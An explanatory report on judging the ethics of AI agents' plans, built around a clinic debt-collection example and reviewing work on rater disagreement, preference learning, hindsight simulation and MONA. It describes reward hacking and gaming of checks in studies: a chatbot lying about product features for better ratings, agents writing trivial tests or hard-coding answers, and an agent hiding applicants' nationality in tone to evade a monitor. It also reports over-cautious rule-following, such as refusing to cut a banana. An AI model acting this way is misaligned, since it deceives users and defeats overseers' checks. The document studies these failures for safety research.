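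Much of the later work has focused on physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which uses text, images and video to test whether models recognise risks of injury and obey a robot's safety limits. A further version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Google's Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, according to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots at work.

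*EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests whether robots respond correctly to hazards, such as spills and electrical equipment, and to ambiguous or malicious requests. Human experts and GPT-6 Astra checked 1,697 draft examples and agreed that 1,545 (91%) were correct. The experts reviewed the other 152 again, and the researchers revised 71 and removed 65. In the finished benchmark, the right response is most often to carry out the task with extra precautions rather than refuse. That would also be a good response to the clinic's plan, since the clinic can collect its money without using postcodes.

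Checking a draft answer is easier than coming up with one, and a reviewer may accept an answer that she wouldn't have given herself. Removing examples that people disagreed about for moral reasons can also make the remaining ones look less controversial than real life.

*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) is the closest of these studies to the clinic's situation, because people in it judged the ethics of written business proposals. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the 74 proposals in answer to consultancy problems, working either as a single agent or as an organisation of several. The raters didn't know which had produced a proposal or what score an AI grader had given it. They first ticked the areas of ethics the proposal touched on, then gave it one of four ratings, from "serious violation" to "actively ethical".

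People rated the organisations' proposals as less ethical than the single agents' proposals. The average scores were 0.38 for organisations and 0.70 for single agents (higher is more ethical), leaving out 14 cases in which the single agent had refused the task. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance. This suggests people can pick up ethical differences between proposals without knowing who wrote them, at least on average across many proposals.

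The correlation between the AI grader's ranking of individual proposals and the human ranking was 0.57, or 0.65 with refusals excluded. The grader and the human raters broadly agreed about which proposals were worse, but they often ranked particular pairs differently.

| Study | What people judged | How closely the judgements matched |
|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV | Whether an instruction is undesirable | Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels 83.6% of the time |
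| *SciFi-Benchmark* | What a fictional robot or AI should do | Models with written rules matched the human votes 95.8% of the time |
| *EmbodiSafety* | Whether a draft example is correct | Experts and GPT-6 Astra both accepted 91% of the drafts |
| *EmbodiSafety* | Whether a model's answer matches the reference | Two human graders agreed 99% of the time |
| *AI Organizations* | How ethical a business proposal is | The AI grader's ranking correlated with people's at 0.57 |

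None of these figures measures how often two people, working separately, agree about whether a plan is ethical. The 99% figure is the closest to a comparison between people, but those graders were marking answers against an existing reference, which makes agreement likely. A developer who wants to know whether raters agree about plans like the clinic's has to give the same plans to several people and compare their answers before anyone discusses them.

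### Appropriate is not the same as ethical

People often object to a plan because it seems out of place, which is different from thinking it morally wrong. Whether a plan is appropriate depends on the agent's role, local custom and the situation. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot told to pick up a chainsaw and cut a leg off a table. The instruction is reasonable for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

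Some rules are also appropriate in one place and absurd in another. One rule that Sermanet and colleagues' system wrote for robots was "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision." Most owners would delete it, but Sermanet and colleagues point out that a healthcare facility might want a person to supervise its robots at all times. *ARC* similarly notes that ASIMOV-Agentic tests how a model behaves but doesn't establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

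The clinic's agent could easily write a plan that is appropriate but unethical. Suppose every dentist in town sorts late payers by postcode, the letters are polite and professional, and the agent has permission to send them. The plan then fits the agent's role and local custom, but it treats people on poorer streets worse than others who owe the same. An agent could also act inappropriately without wronging anybody, for example by signing every reminder "Lots of love from all of us at the clinic".

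To tell whether a plan is unethical or just strange, it can help to ask whether the objection to it would remain if everyone did the same thing. If all dentists signed their bills "with love", patients would soon stop finding it strange. They would also get used to dentists sorting patients by postcode, but more patients would be treated unfairly if every dentist did it.

A rater who judges a plan by whether it feels normal will tend to miss wrongs that are customary. ASIMOV's labels also don't distinguish an ethical plan from one that only feels normal, because Sermanet and colleagues chose to measure "desirability", which covers people's preferences as well as their safety. That is useful for a household robot, whose owner wants it to be both safe and tactful. But a reward model trained on such labels could give an unfair plan a high score because it is tactful.

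### What people notice that no rule lists

Still, people can recognise problems that nobody has thought to write down. A developer could give an agent rules for debt letters, such as no threats, no false statements and no calls after nine in the evening, and the postcode plan would satisfy all three.

Written rules can also block harmless or helpful actions. The model that objected to cutting an egg also objected to cutting a banana, because it classed the banana as a fragile item. Sermanet and colleagues call the banana objection a failure of common sense. They add that a robot following Isaac Asimov's first law, which forbids injuring a human being, might refuse to perform life-saving surgery. Their system can amend a rule when a language model generates a case that breaks it, for example by telling the robot to minimise harm instead. However, they conclude that rules will never cover every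 case, and that whoever applies them needs common sense to understand their purpose.

Common sense of this kind often comes from knowing the people involved. Suppose the clinic's receptionist recognises one of the addresses as a refuge for women who have left violent partners. The receptionist would see at once that step five is dangerous, because it would pass that address to a debt-collection agency, which might send someone to the door. Few developers would think to write a rule about this, and the agent may have no way of finding out what the building is.

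She needs to see the address, though. The agent presents its plan before running step one, so she would read the words "name, address and balance" without seeing any names or addresses. To benefit from what she knows, the agent would have to show her the actual list before sending anything to the agency.

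## Whose judgement should count, and how should effectiveness be weighed against ethics?

The clinic gains if the agent recovers more money, while the patients bear most of the harm if the plan is unfair. The manager therefore has a conflict of interest when she rates the plan. Even if she rates it honestly, she will probably give too little weight to patients' families, because she sees the money come in but not what the letters do to them.

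Economists use "externality" for a cost that falls on people who had no part in a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to an agent that orders supplies for a company. Its orders can cut a rival's revenue or put workers at risk, although neither the rival nor the workers authorised the agent.

*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of agents that operate people's online accounts, finds that user control encourages investment in agents but generally leaves too little incentive to reduce risks to third parties. Liability or certification rules would have to supply the rest of that incentive. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artefacts it examined, but those people seldom got notice or a way to challenge what the agent did.

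*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) is more optimistic, predicting that agents trained to be harmless will rarely propose a plan that overtly hurts others if the user means well. That prediction is extrapolated from how chatbots behave. The postcode plan wouldn't be evidence against it, because that plan's harm isn't overt.

### Who could judge instead?

| Judge | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
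| The user | Knows the goal and the circumstances, and is responsible for the result | Gains from plans that push costs onto others |
| Paid raters | Have no stake in the clinic's income and can judge thousands of plans | Don't know the patients, and work to the developer's instructions |
| Experts, such as a debt adviser | Recognise harms and legal problems that others miss | Are scarce and expensive, and may share their profession's blind spots |
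| Affected people | Know what a final notice does to a household | Have interests of their own, and may be hard to find |

Affected people have a conflict of interest too. A patient who owes £400 might reject any plan to collect it. The clinic could reduce this problem by consulting patients who fell behind but have since paid, because they know what the letters are like and no longer have a bill to avoid.

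*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests choosing raters from among the people a harm would affect most directly. One reason is fairness, and another is that these people tend to know more about the harm. That knowledge helps in judging a plan's ethics much more than its effectiveness, so the clinic would do better to ask the manager about the money and the patients about how the plan treats them than to look for one person who can judge both.

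### How much does the choice of raters matter?

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. In one analysis, the researchers let a small group choose the model it rated highest, then calculated how well that choice suited everybody else. Choices by 100 American men tended to suit the population less well than choices by a representative sample of 100 Americans. When 100 white Americans chose, the average for the whole population seemed to go up slightly, but people who weren't white were worse off, which a developer who looked only at the average would have missed.

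No model suited everyone. When the most popular model among Americans appeared beside three others, people chose it at most 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random.

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge a chatbot's answers to prompts related to gender. Raters of the same answer gave different scores about 85% of the time, though a 4 and a 5 counted as different. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, but people in the same group also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44. A panel therefore can't rely on one woman to speak for all women, or one patient to speak for all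 patients.

A varied panel also helps little if the options are all alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about answers that reflected different values, such as a religious or a secular response to grief. The English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same request, in 60–80% of cases none of them leaned towards traditional values, or towards economic and physical security. Asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" worked better than collecting answers from all 21. If the clinic's agent writes two plans that both rank patients by likelihood of paying, raters can't express the view that it shouldn't rank them at all by choosing between the plans.

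If people differ this much, a developer might train a separate agent for each user. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *PRISM-X* with 530 of the original PRISM participants. A model trained on everyone's ratings together scored 4.3 points higher on a 100-point scale than an ordinary one, and a version that also adapted to each participant gained only another 1.5. Both trained versions were more sycophantic, meaning they flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Training a separate agent for each user would also worsen the manager's conflict of interest, since her agent would learn from her and not from her patients.

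A developer also can't easily replace affected people with a simulation. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and showed it the same conversations. It picked the person's favourite of four models 40% of the time. Participants' own ratings and rankings matched on the favourite 69% of the time, so human inconsistency doesn't fully explain the simulation's errors. The simulation came close to the overall order of the four models, which suggests it could help estimate average preferences, but it would be a poor substitute for one particular patient.

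In all these studies, people judged answers written for them. The results show that users disagree with one another, but they don't show how often users would disagree with the people their plans affect.

### How the format decides the winner

Suppose ten people rate two plans for the clinic. Plan A ranks patients by postcode, and plan B sends everyone the same reminder. All ten raters give B a 7. Seven of them give A an 8, and the other three give it a 1.

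| Way of counting | Plan A | Plan B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won | 70% | 30% | A |
| Mean rating | 5.9 | 7.0 | B |

Both rows reflect the same opinions. The comparison counts a mild preference for A and a strong objection to it as one vote each, while the mean reflects how far apart the scores are. If the three objectors had given A a 6, A would still have won 70% of comparisons, but its mean would have been 7.4, enough to win on that measure too.

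Taking the mean of the ratings assumes that one person's 1 is as bad as another's, but some people give lower marks than others. It also rewards exaggeration, because a rater who thinks a plan deserves a 6 can do more to stop it by giving it a 1.

### Preference learning as a Borda count

Developers who train on comparisons usually fit a Bradley-Terry model to many people's pooled choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this produces when raters differ in ways the reward model's inputs don't capture. They call the missing information "hidden context". In the clinic example, the reward model learns that A won 70% of comparisons but not that the same three people objected every time.

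They proved that the reward model puts the options in the same order as a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option credit for every rival it beats:

Borda count of a plan = the average, over all the other plans, of the share of raters who prefer it

The proof assumes that:

- the developer picks pairs at random, with every pair equally likely;
- there is no limit to the number of comparisons;
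- the reward model can give any score to any plan;
- training includes a penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best solution.

The Borda count picks the majority's favourite when there are only two plans, but when there are more, the other plans on the list can change the winner. Suppose the developer adds plans C and D, which send a final notice to everybody, and all ten raters give both a 3.

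| Plan | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 30% | – | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| C | 30% | 0% | – | 50% | 27% |
| D | 30% | 0% | 50% | – | 27% |

B now comes first, although most raters still prefer A to each of the other plans. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failing of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that wins every head-to-head contest. Here the failing helps the three objectors, but only because the developer added two bad plans. If the developer had added only C, A would have won by 70% to 65%.

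Raters can also take advantage of the rule. If the seven supporters of A pretended to prefer C and D to B, B's count would fall to 30% and A would win again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that comparisons do rank plans by their mean ratings if raters' scores scatter around the mean in the same way for every plan, independently of one another. In the clinic example, the scatter differs between the plans, because everyone gives B a 7 while A gets either an 8 or a 1. Better training wouldn't fix this, because an objector who gives A a 1 makes the same choices between A and B as one who gives it a 6. No method can recover the mean from those choices alone.

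Their example is a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from poorer families. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the few who need the money. Similarly, an agent could learn to stop offering instalments if most of its raters can pay a dentist's bill at once.

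But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous if it means catering to the people with the most extreme preferences. The theorem is also only a rough guide to real training, where comparisons are limited and developers don't pick pairs evenly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write an unlimited number of answers and changes as its developers collect more data.

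### What one overall score hides

So far, each rater has given a single score that mixes effectiveness with ethics. Suppose the raters score the two separately.

| | Effectiveness | Ethics | Average | Meets an ethical minimum of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | No |
| Plan B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | Yes |

A has the higher average despite a serious ethical fault, because its effectiveness score is seven points above its ethics score. B would win only if ethics counted for more than 57% of the total. If the clinic instead rejects any plan that scores below 5 for ethics, B wins however much money A would bring in.

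People can notice good and bad qualities in the same thing. Ali and colleagues asked for five separate scores, and about a fifth of the answers rated as emotionally aware were also rated as toxic, which one overall score would have hidden.

Combining the two questions can also weaken what an AI system learns about harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a set of comparisons in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 4% of the jailbreaks. A model trained on both kinds of comparison, without labels to distinguish them, did so for 25%. But the first model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers, so a developer can't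 just drop the question about helpfulness.

Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer and to mark down answers with a wide range. The best version preferred the harmful answer for 13% of jailbreaks and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. For the clinic, a wide range would at least be a reason to look again at a plan that some raters like and others find outrageous. But such a system would also mark down a good but controversial plan.

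### Minimum standards and vetoes

A minimum ethics score stops a plan from making up for bad treatment with money, but it creates two problems. If the minimum is 5.0, a plan that scores 4.9 fails and one that scores 5.0 passes, although no rater could tell them apart. And if only effectiveness counts above the minimum, a plan that scores 10 for effectiveness and 5 for ethics beats one that scores 9 for both. Rejecting plans below the minimum and then counting both scores for the rest avoids the second problem.

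The clinic also has to decide whose ethics score must reach the minimum. If seven raters give a plan 7 for ethics and three give it 1, the mean is 5.2 and the plan passes, even though three people think it seriously wrong. If the lowest score has to reach 5, one careless or hostile rater can block any plan.

How a developer handles disagreement among raters affects what the model learns. Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity ratings and found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's view. Averaging the ratings did almost as well. Using only answers that all raters agreed on did worst, perhaps partly because it left much less to train on. Another language model, which usually agreed with human experts, scored the results. Majority voting probably loses useful warnings, but that doesn't mean a single rater's warning should always be enough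 to reject a plan.

A veto gives one person or group the power to stop a plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the example of a language model that can write stories copied from copyrighted work. Most users might enjoy the stories, but the copyright holders could have a right to refuse. The veto is only for claims that people can reasonably make, so somebody still has to decide which objections are reasonable. At the clinic, a patient could reasonably veto being treated more harshly because of where she lives, but not a polite request to pay what she owes.

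The law can set a minimum standard that the manager can't lower to suit herself. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) proposes that an agent shouldn't do anything that would be illegal for its user to do. But many unfair plans are legal, and the postcode plan may be one of them, depending on the country.

AI companies set many of the other standards. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document of values and rules for its models, which the company revises partly in response to public feedback. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people, found that they largely agreed with the document, and made some changes where they didn't. It also released CoVal, a dataset in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked answers and wrote their own criteria for a good one. These efforts give the public real influence, but the company decides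 which suggestions to adopt.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) gave the public a more direct role by training a model on principles they supplied. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on a developer's principles. This is encouraging, but less bias in a chatbot's answers doesn't show that the public would write good rules for debt letters.

### Follow the user, represent many people or fit the role?

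Someone who thinks an agent should **follow its user within limits** can point out that the user knows the job and is responsible for it. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces in part, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. It tells Claude to consider how many people a harm affects and whether they consented, and not to assume that an unhelpful answer is safe. It also generally holds Claude to a higher standard for actions nobody asked for, which matters here because the manager asked for the overdue money and the agent came up with the postcodes.

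The main objection is that nearly all the protection against unethical plans depends on the limits. If no limit covers the use of postcodes, the agent follows a user who profits from using them. A harm too small to trigger a limit in one clinic can also become large when thousands of clinics use the same agent.

Others want AI systems to **represent many people's values**. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats disagreement as something a model should reflect rather than noise to average away. It separates the question of how a model should handle disagreement from that of whose judgements define success. Ali and colleagues describe three ways a model can reflect disagreement. It can offer several reasonable answers, take on a particular point of view when asked, or give answers in the same proportions as people's opinions.

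These methods are harder to apply to an agent, which usually has to carry out one plan. If 70% of people favoured the postcode ranking, an agent that matched their opinions would use it in seven months out of ten, which would satisfy neither side. Showing the manager several plans and explaining who objects to each would be more useful, but she would still have to choose. The main objection is that knowing accurately what people think doesn't settle what the agent should do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters are insensitive to a kind of discrimination, a system trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm.

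Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose **norms suited to the agent's role** instead. They argue that preferences are a poor target because they change, depend on context and can be unacceptable. A good assistant helps its user but also respects other people, and might refuse to harm them directly. In their view, everyone with a stake should negotiate the standards for each role. Ratings would still be useful evidence of what those standards require. They say raters who judge whether an answer is "harmless" are already applying a standard rather than reporting what they personally like.

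For the clinic, this would mean asking raters "Is this how a good billing assistant should treat patients?" instead of "Which plan do you prefer?" The manager can answer no to the first question and still admit that she wants the money. Patients' groups, dentists and developers could also agree once on a rule about postcodes, so that no patient would have to discover the ranking and complain.

The main objection is that people may not agree on the norms, and those with more power may get their way. For example, dentists have professional bodies to negotiate for them, which people who owe them money generally lack. A norm can also just be a bad custom, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive.

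## Should people judge a plan before or after seeing its results?

People can judge the clinic's plan before anyone knows its results (foresight feedback) or afterwards (hindsight feedback). The results used for hindsight feedback can be real or simulated.

Ratings made before or after the results can both teach an agent the wrong thing. A manager who rates the plan in advance is rating her own forecast of how it will go, so the agent can get a higher rating by making that forecast more optimistic. It could add the sentence "most patients settle promptly after a final notice" and change nothing else. That sentence wouldn't raise the rating if she rated the plan after thirty days, because she would know how much money came in. But she would know it from a results sheet, and an agent trained on her reaction to the sheet can learn to make it look better without improving the results. It could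 count promised instalments as money recovered, or leave the clinic's phone number off the letters so that fewer patients ring to complain.

In 2025, one research team proposed showing raters the results before asking for their opinion, while another proposed keeping results out of the approval that trains the agent.

### The case for showing results first

Advice usually helps or harms people through what they do next, so someone who rates it on the spot has to guess the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that the AI's own words influence this guess. They compare two ways of valuing what an AI has told someone:

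Foresight value = the benefit to expect, going by what the person believes after hearing from the AI

Hindsight value = the benefit to expect, going by what a separate simulator holds to be true

The AI's words can change what a person does whether the person judges the plan before or after seeing its results, but they can change the estimate of how well the plan will go only if the person judges it beforehand.

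Suppose the manager expects £12,000 after reading the plan. A simulator given the accounts and letters, but not the plan's promises, predicts £9,000. A more confident plan might raise her estimate to £14,000, but the simulator's would stay at £9,000. The agent can raise the simulator's estimate only by proposing letters that the simulator predicts will bring in more money.

The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works like this for a chatbot that gives advice:

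1. A user, real or simulated, asks the chatbot for advice and then decides what to do.
2. A language model acting as the simulator works out what follows, such as whether the television they bought has the feature they wanted.
3. A rater sees this result together with the conversation, and picks the better of two such conversations.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices, using either a reward model or direct preference optimisation.

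Simulating the results means that nobody has to buy a bad television to produce the training data.

Liang and colleagues tried this with chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the user had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as the user, the simulator and the rater, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The training therefore used no human preferences.

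The researchers also calculated how much each user really benefited. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the cheapest suitable product's price divided by the price paid, so someone who paid £400 when a suitable product was available for £300 scored 0.75.

When the chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, users' satisfaction rose steadily during training while their actual benefit fell. In the shopping task, benefit ended below zero, so users would have been better off buying nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two of the three products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, though none did. A chatbot trained with simulated results told the customer the truth, and satisfaction and benefit both rose during its training.

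The researchers then tested two finished shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement to meet, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and they could keep or return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with simulated results |
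|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row couldn't have told the honest chatbot from the misleading one. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's initial satisfaction also had no detectable relationship to how much they benefited.

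The differences are large, but the study used only ten shopping scenarios, with answers the chatbots had written in advance. It therefore shows more about how people react to those answers than about how often either chatbot would mislead someone. The researchers also told the participants what requirements to shop for, rather than letting them use their own.

A bigger difficulty for plans is that the "result" in this study was a fact the chatbot already knew. The simulator only had to check whether the product had 8K resolution. To simulate the clinic's results, it would have to predict how several hundred patients would respond to a final notice, which is what the manager finds hard. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long processes with many stages.

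They argue that mistakes in the simulator do less damage than mistakes in a rater's forecast, because the AI has no way to encourage them. The agent indeed can't make the simulator predict that patients like final notices, but it can still benefit from errors it didn't cause. For example, if the simulator wrongly assumes that patients never change dentist, it will understate the damage harsh letters do, and training will favour such letters.

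### The case for keeping results out

An agent that acts over several steps can set up a trick in one step and collect the reward in a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this behavior because it credits early steps for later rewards, whether or not anyone understands how those steps led to them.

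Their method, whose full name is "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", cuts this connection. The two training objectives look like this:

Ordinary reinforcement learning: choose the action that maximises r(now) + the expected sum of all later rewards

MONA: choose the action that maximises rᴵ(now) + rᴬ(now)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for the current step, and rᴬ is an overseer's approval, which scores how useful the step seems for everything that comes afterwards. The agent's training is short-sighted ("myopic"), so all the long-term thinking it rewards has to come from the overseer. She must not base her approval on what happened after the step.

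Suppose the clinic's agent begins by deciding how to measure its own success. It can count only money that has arrived, or also count money that patients have promised. The manager finds the second measure slightly odd and gives it a lower score, but she doesn't realize that it would make any later result look better.

| First step | Approval now | Expected reward later | Total under ordinary training | Total under MONA |
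|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count money received | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Count money received or promised | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training favours the generous measure because the later reward more than makes up for the reviewer's doubts. MONA leaves out that later reward, so it favours the honest measure as long as the reviewer likes it slightly more, even if she doesn't detect the trick in the generous one.

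The table also shows why rating each step isn't enough by itself. The manager scored the first step under both methods, but ordinary training then added up the rewards for all the steps. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said that many people now use the name "process supervision" for this approach, in which the agent gets feedback on individual steps but is still optimised for the total.

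The paper's Theorem 3.1 states the difference in terms of incentives. An agent has a "control incentive" over something if the agent could score higher by controlling it directly. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent choosing an action has this incentive over the current state and reward and all later states and rewards. Under MONA, it has this incentive only over the current state, the immediate reward and the current approval.

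The short proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent has an incentive to influence something if a path runs from its action, through that thing, to something that counts towards the action's score. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the current action's score, so no such path runs through the future.

The theorem covers what training rewards, which can differ from what the agent does. An agent could still learn the first half of a trick because it happens to look good, and then learn the second half separately. And because training still rewards the manager's approval of the current step, a MONA agent still has a reason to mislead her about that step.

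### Three experiments with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three artificial tasks, each designed to encourage cheating and make it easy to spot. Both methods used the same rewards for each step. All judgments during training came from software, not people. A language model rated the first step of the programming task, another monitored the loan summaries, and a programmed function supplied approval in the camera game.

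**Tests and code.** In the first task, the agent (Gemini 1.5 Flash) received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the solution. Its reward depended on how many of its own tests the code passed. The model that scored the tests had instructions to check whether they were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem.

After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the agent had learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It received less reward from its own tests but did better on a separate set that the researchers had held back. The pattern was similar across ten training runs of each method.

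Gemini already knew how to solve problems like these, so the researchers made the agent start out worse by telling it to act as a "bad programmer", which left room for improvement. They think this instruction subtly affected how it learned.

The second task, judging loan applications, is similar to the clinic's because the agent had to assess people's finances without using an unfair characteristic. The researchers invented applications in which the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. An applicant's income and expenses pointed to the correct decision only 70% of the time.

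The agent first summarised the application, and a monitoring model penalised any hint of nationality. The agent then decided whether to grant the loan from the summary alone, scoring 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. Without nationality, the best possible average score was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The agent trained in the ordinary way scored higher than that, though its summaries hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. One pair of applications described a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, and differed only in nationality. The agent presented these figures as a good sign for the Welsh teacher, but warned that they left the English teacher "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, this agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and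 swapping the nationalities made almost no difference to its score.

The clinic's agent could do the same with postcodes. If a developer penalised it for mentioning postcodes but still rewarded it for the money recovered, it might start describing patients on poorer streets as "slow to engage" and ranking them by that label.

The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still didn't mention nationality openly and continued to convey it through tone. The monitor evidently had little effect on this agent's behavior, so the experiment is better evidence for removing the later reward than for the value of the monitor's approval.

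In the third task, the camera game, the agent moved around a grid of sixteen squares and was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ended the game when it detected a box going in. Each box in the hole was worth a point, so the agent could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

The researchers generated approval with a function that scored each position by how well a program with the intended behaviour would do from there. An agent optimised for a single step of this approval pushed one box in and stopped. When the researchers optimised over more steps, the agent learned to block the camera.

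They also added random errors to the approval, which made it more like a real overseer's. The single-step agent then failed at the task more often. Letting it optimise over a few more steps restored good performance without cheating, provided the developer chose the right number of steps. This is encouraging for overseers who make random mistakes. It is weaker evidence for overseers who repeat the same mistake, as Planorama's users did when they favoured plans for their wording.

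### When the approval itself comes from results

An obvious way to improve the manager's approval would be to find out what each step leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They had a copy of the model that no longer learned make the loan decision from each summary, and used the result as the approval for that summary.

Cheating came back because the approval now included the agent's later rewards, even though the agent still got no separate credit for them. It learned to write its summaries in a tone that led the other model to the "correct" decision for the applicant's nationality.

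The copy was fixed, so the agent couldn't change it, but the agent still found summaries that steered it. Simulated hindsight could have the same weakness if raters are shown a fixed simulator's forecast.

The researchers list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Applied to the clinic, they would be:

1. The manager imagines finishing the job herself, and approves a step if it would help her do that.
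2. She predicts how useful the step will be, assuming that the agent carries on.
3. She asks someone better at predicting, such as a team of researchers or a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes.
4. She finishes the job herself in a realistic simulation, and approves the step if the simulated result is good.
5. The agent finishes the job in the simulation.
6. The agent finishes the job for real, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

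The first is restrictive because she can approve only steps she would know how to use. The researchers expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it for the programming and loan tasks. Hindsight simulation is probably closest to the fourth, since a person acts on the AI's output and a simulator supplies the result.

Under the third option, better forecasts can be dangerous. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal in a summary and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would see the confident forecast, approve the summary, and unknowingly reward the hidden signal.

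### What foresight can't fix

MONA does not prevent a single misleading step. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned a stored answer, and the researchers had to discourage this with a penalty for long programs. The shopping chatbot that invented an 8K television also needed only one false answer to get a good rating.

Farquhar and colleagues put hindsight simulation in this category. They prefer to keep foresight feedback and give overseers better help with single misleading steps, because they think hindsight encourages tricks that are harder to find. But each team tested only the problem its own method was built to solve. The shopping study didn't look for tricks prepared several steps ahead, and the MONA experiments had no human overseer the agent could influence. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on a task where both kinds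 of cheating are possible.

Relying on an overseer's foresight also means giving up some good strategies that she can't foresee. The standard example is "move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a mistake but later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

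The loss may be smaller than this suggests, because people can often recognise a good idea they wouldn't have had themselves. Filan notes that Lee and the commentators took move 37 seriously as soon as they saw it. The paper also proves that if approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each step, and training works perfectly, a MONA agent gets at least as much reward as the expert. Filan suggested training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass its teacher, and Lindner liked the idea. For plans, though, few raters can measure how well things will go after each step, as the proof requires. If they judge no better than Planorama's users did, MONA may produce an agent that avoids one kind of cheating but isn't very useful.

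### Criticisms and follow-up work

Filan's first criticism concerns the programming task. Under the written instructions, ten trivial but correct tests deserved as high a score as ten thorough ones. He argued that MONA might have avoided the trivial tests only because the scoring model happened to rate thorough ones higher. Lindner agreed that this was probably the main reason, but argued that a human overseer would also rate thorough tests higher, since anyone would think it strange to see the same test ten times.

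That seems reasonable for strange-looking tricks, but plenty of preparation for cheating looks normal. For example, an accountant might use the phrase "Count money received or promised". If the manager rated it 0.85 instead of 0.6, a MONA agent would choose it too.

Filan's second criticism is that an overseer might approve a step because she correctly foresees its good result, without foreseeing the shady way the agent will get it. If she didn't foresee the result, she would have no reason to approve the step, and if she foresaw both, she could refuse. At the clinic, the agent might propose the debt-collection agency with the highest recovery rate. The manager can predict that it will recover more money without knowing that its staff frighten people.

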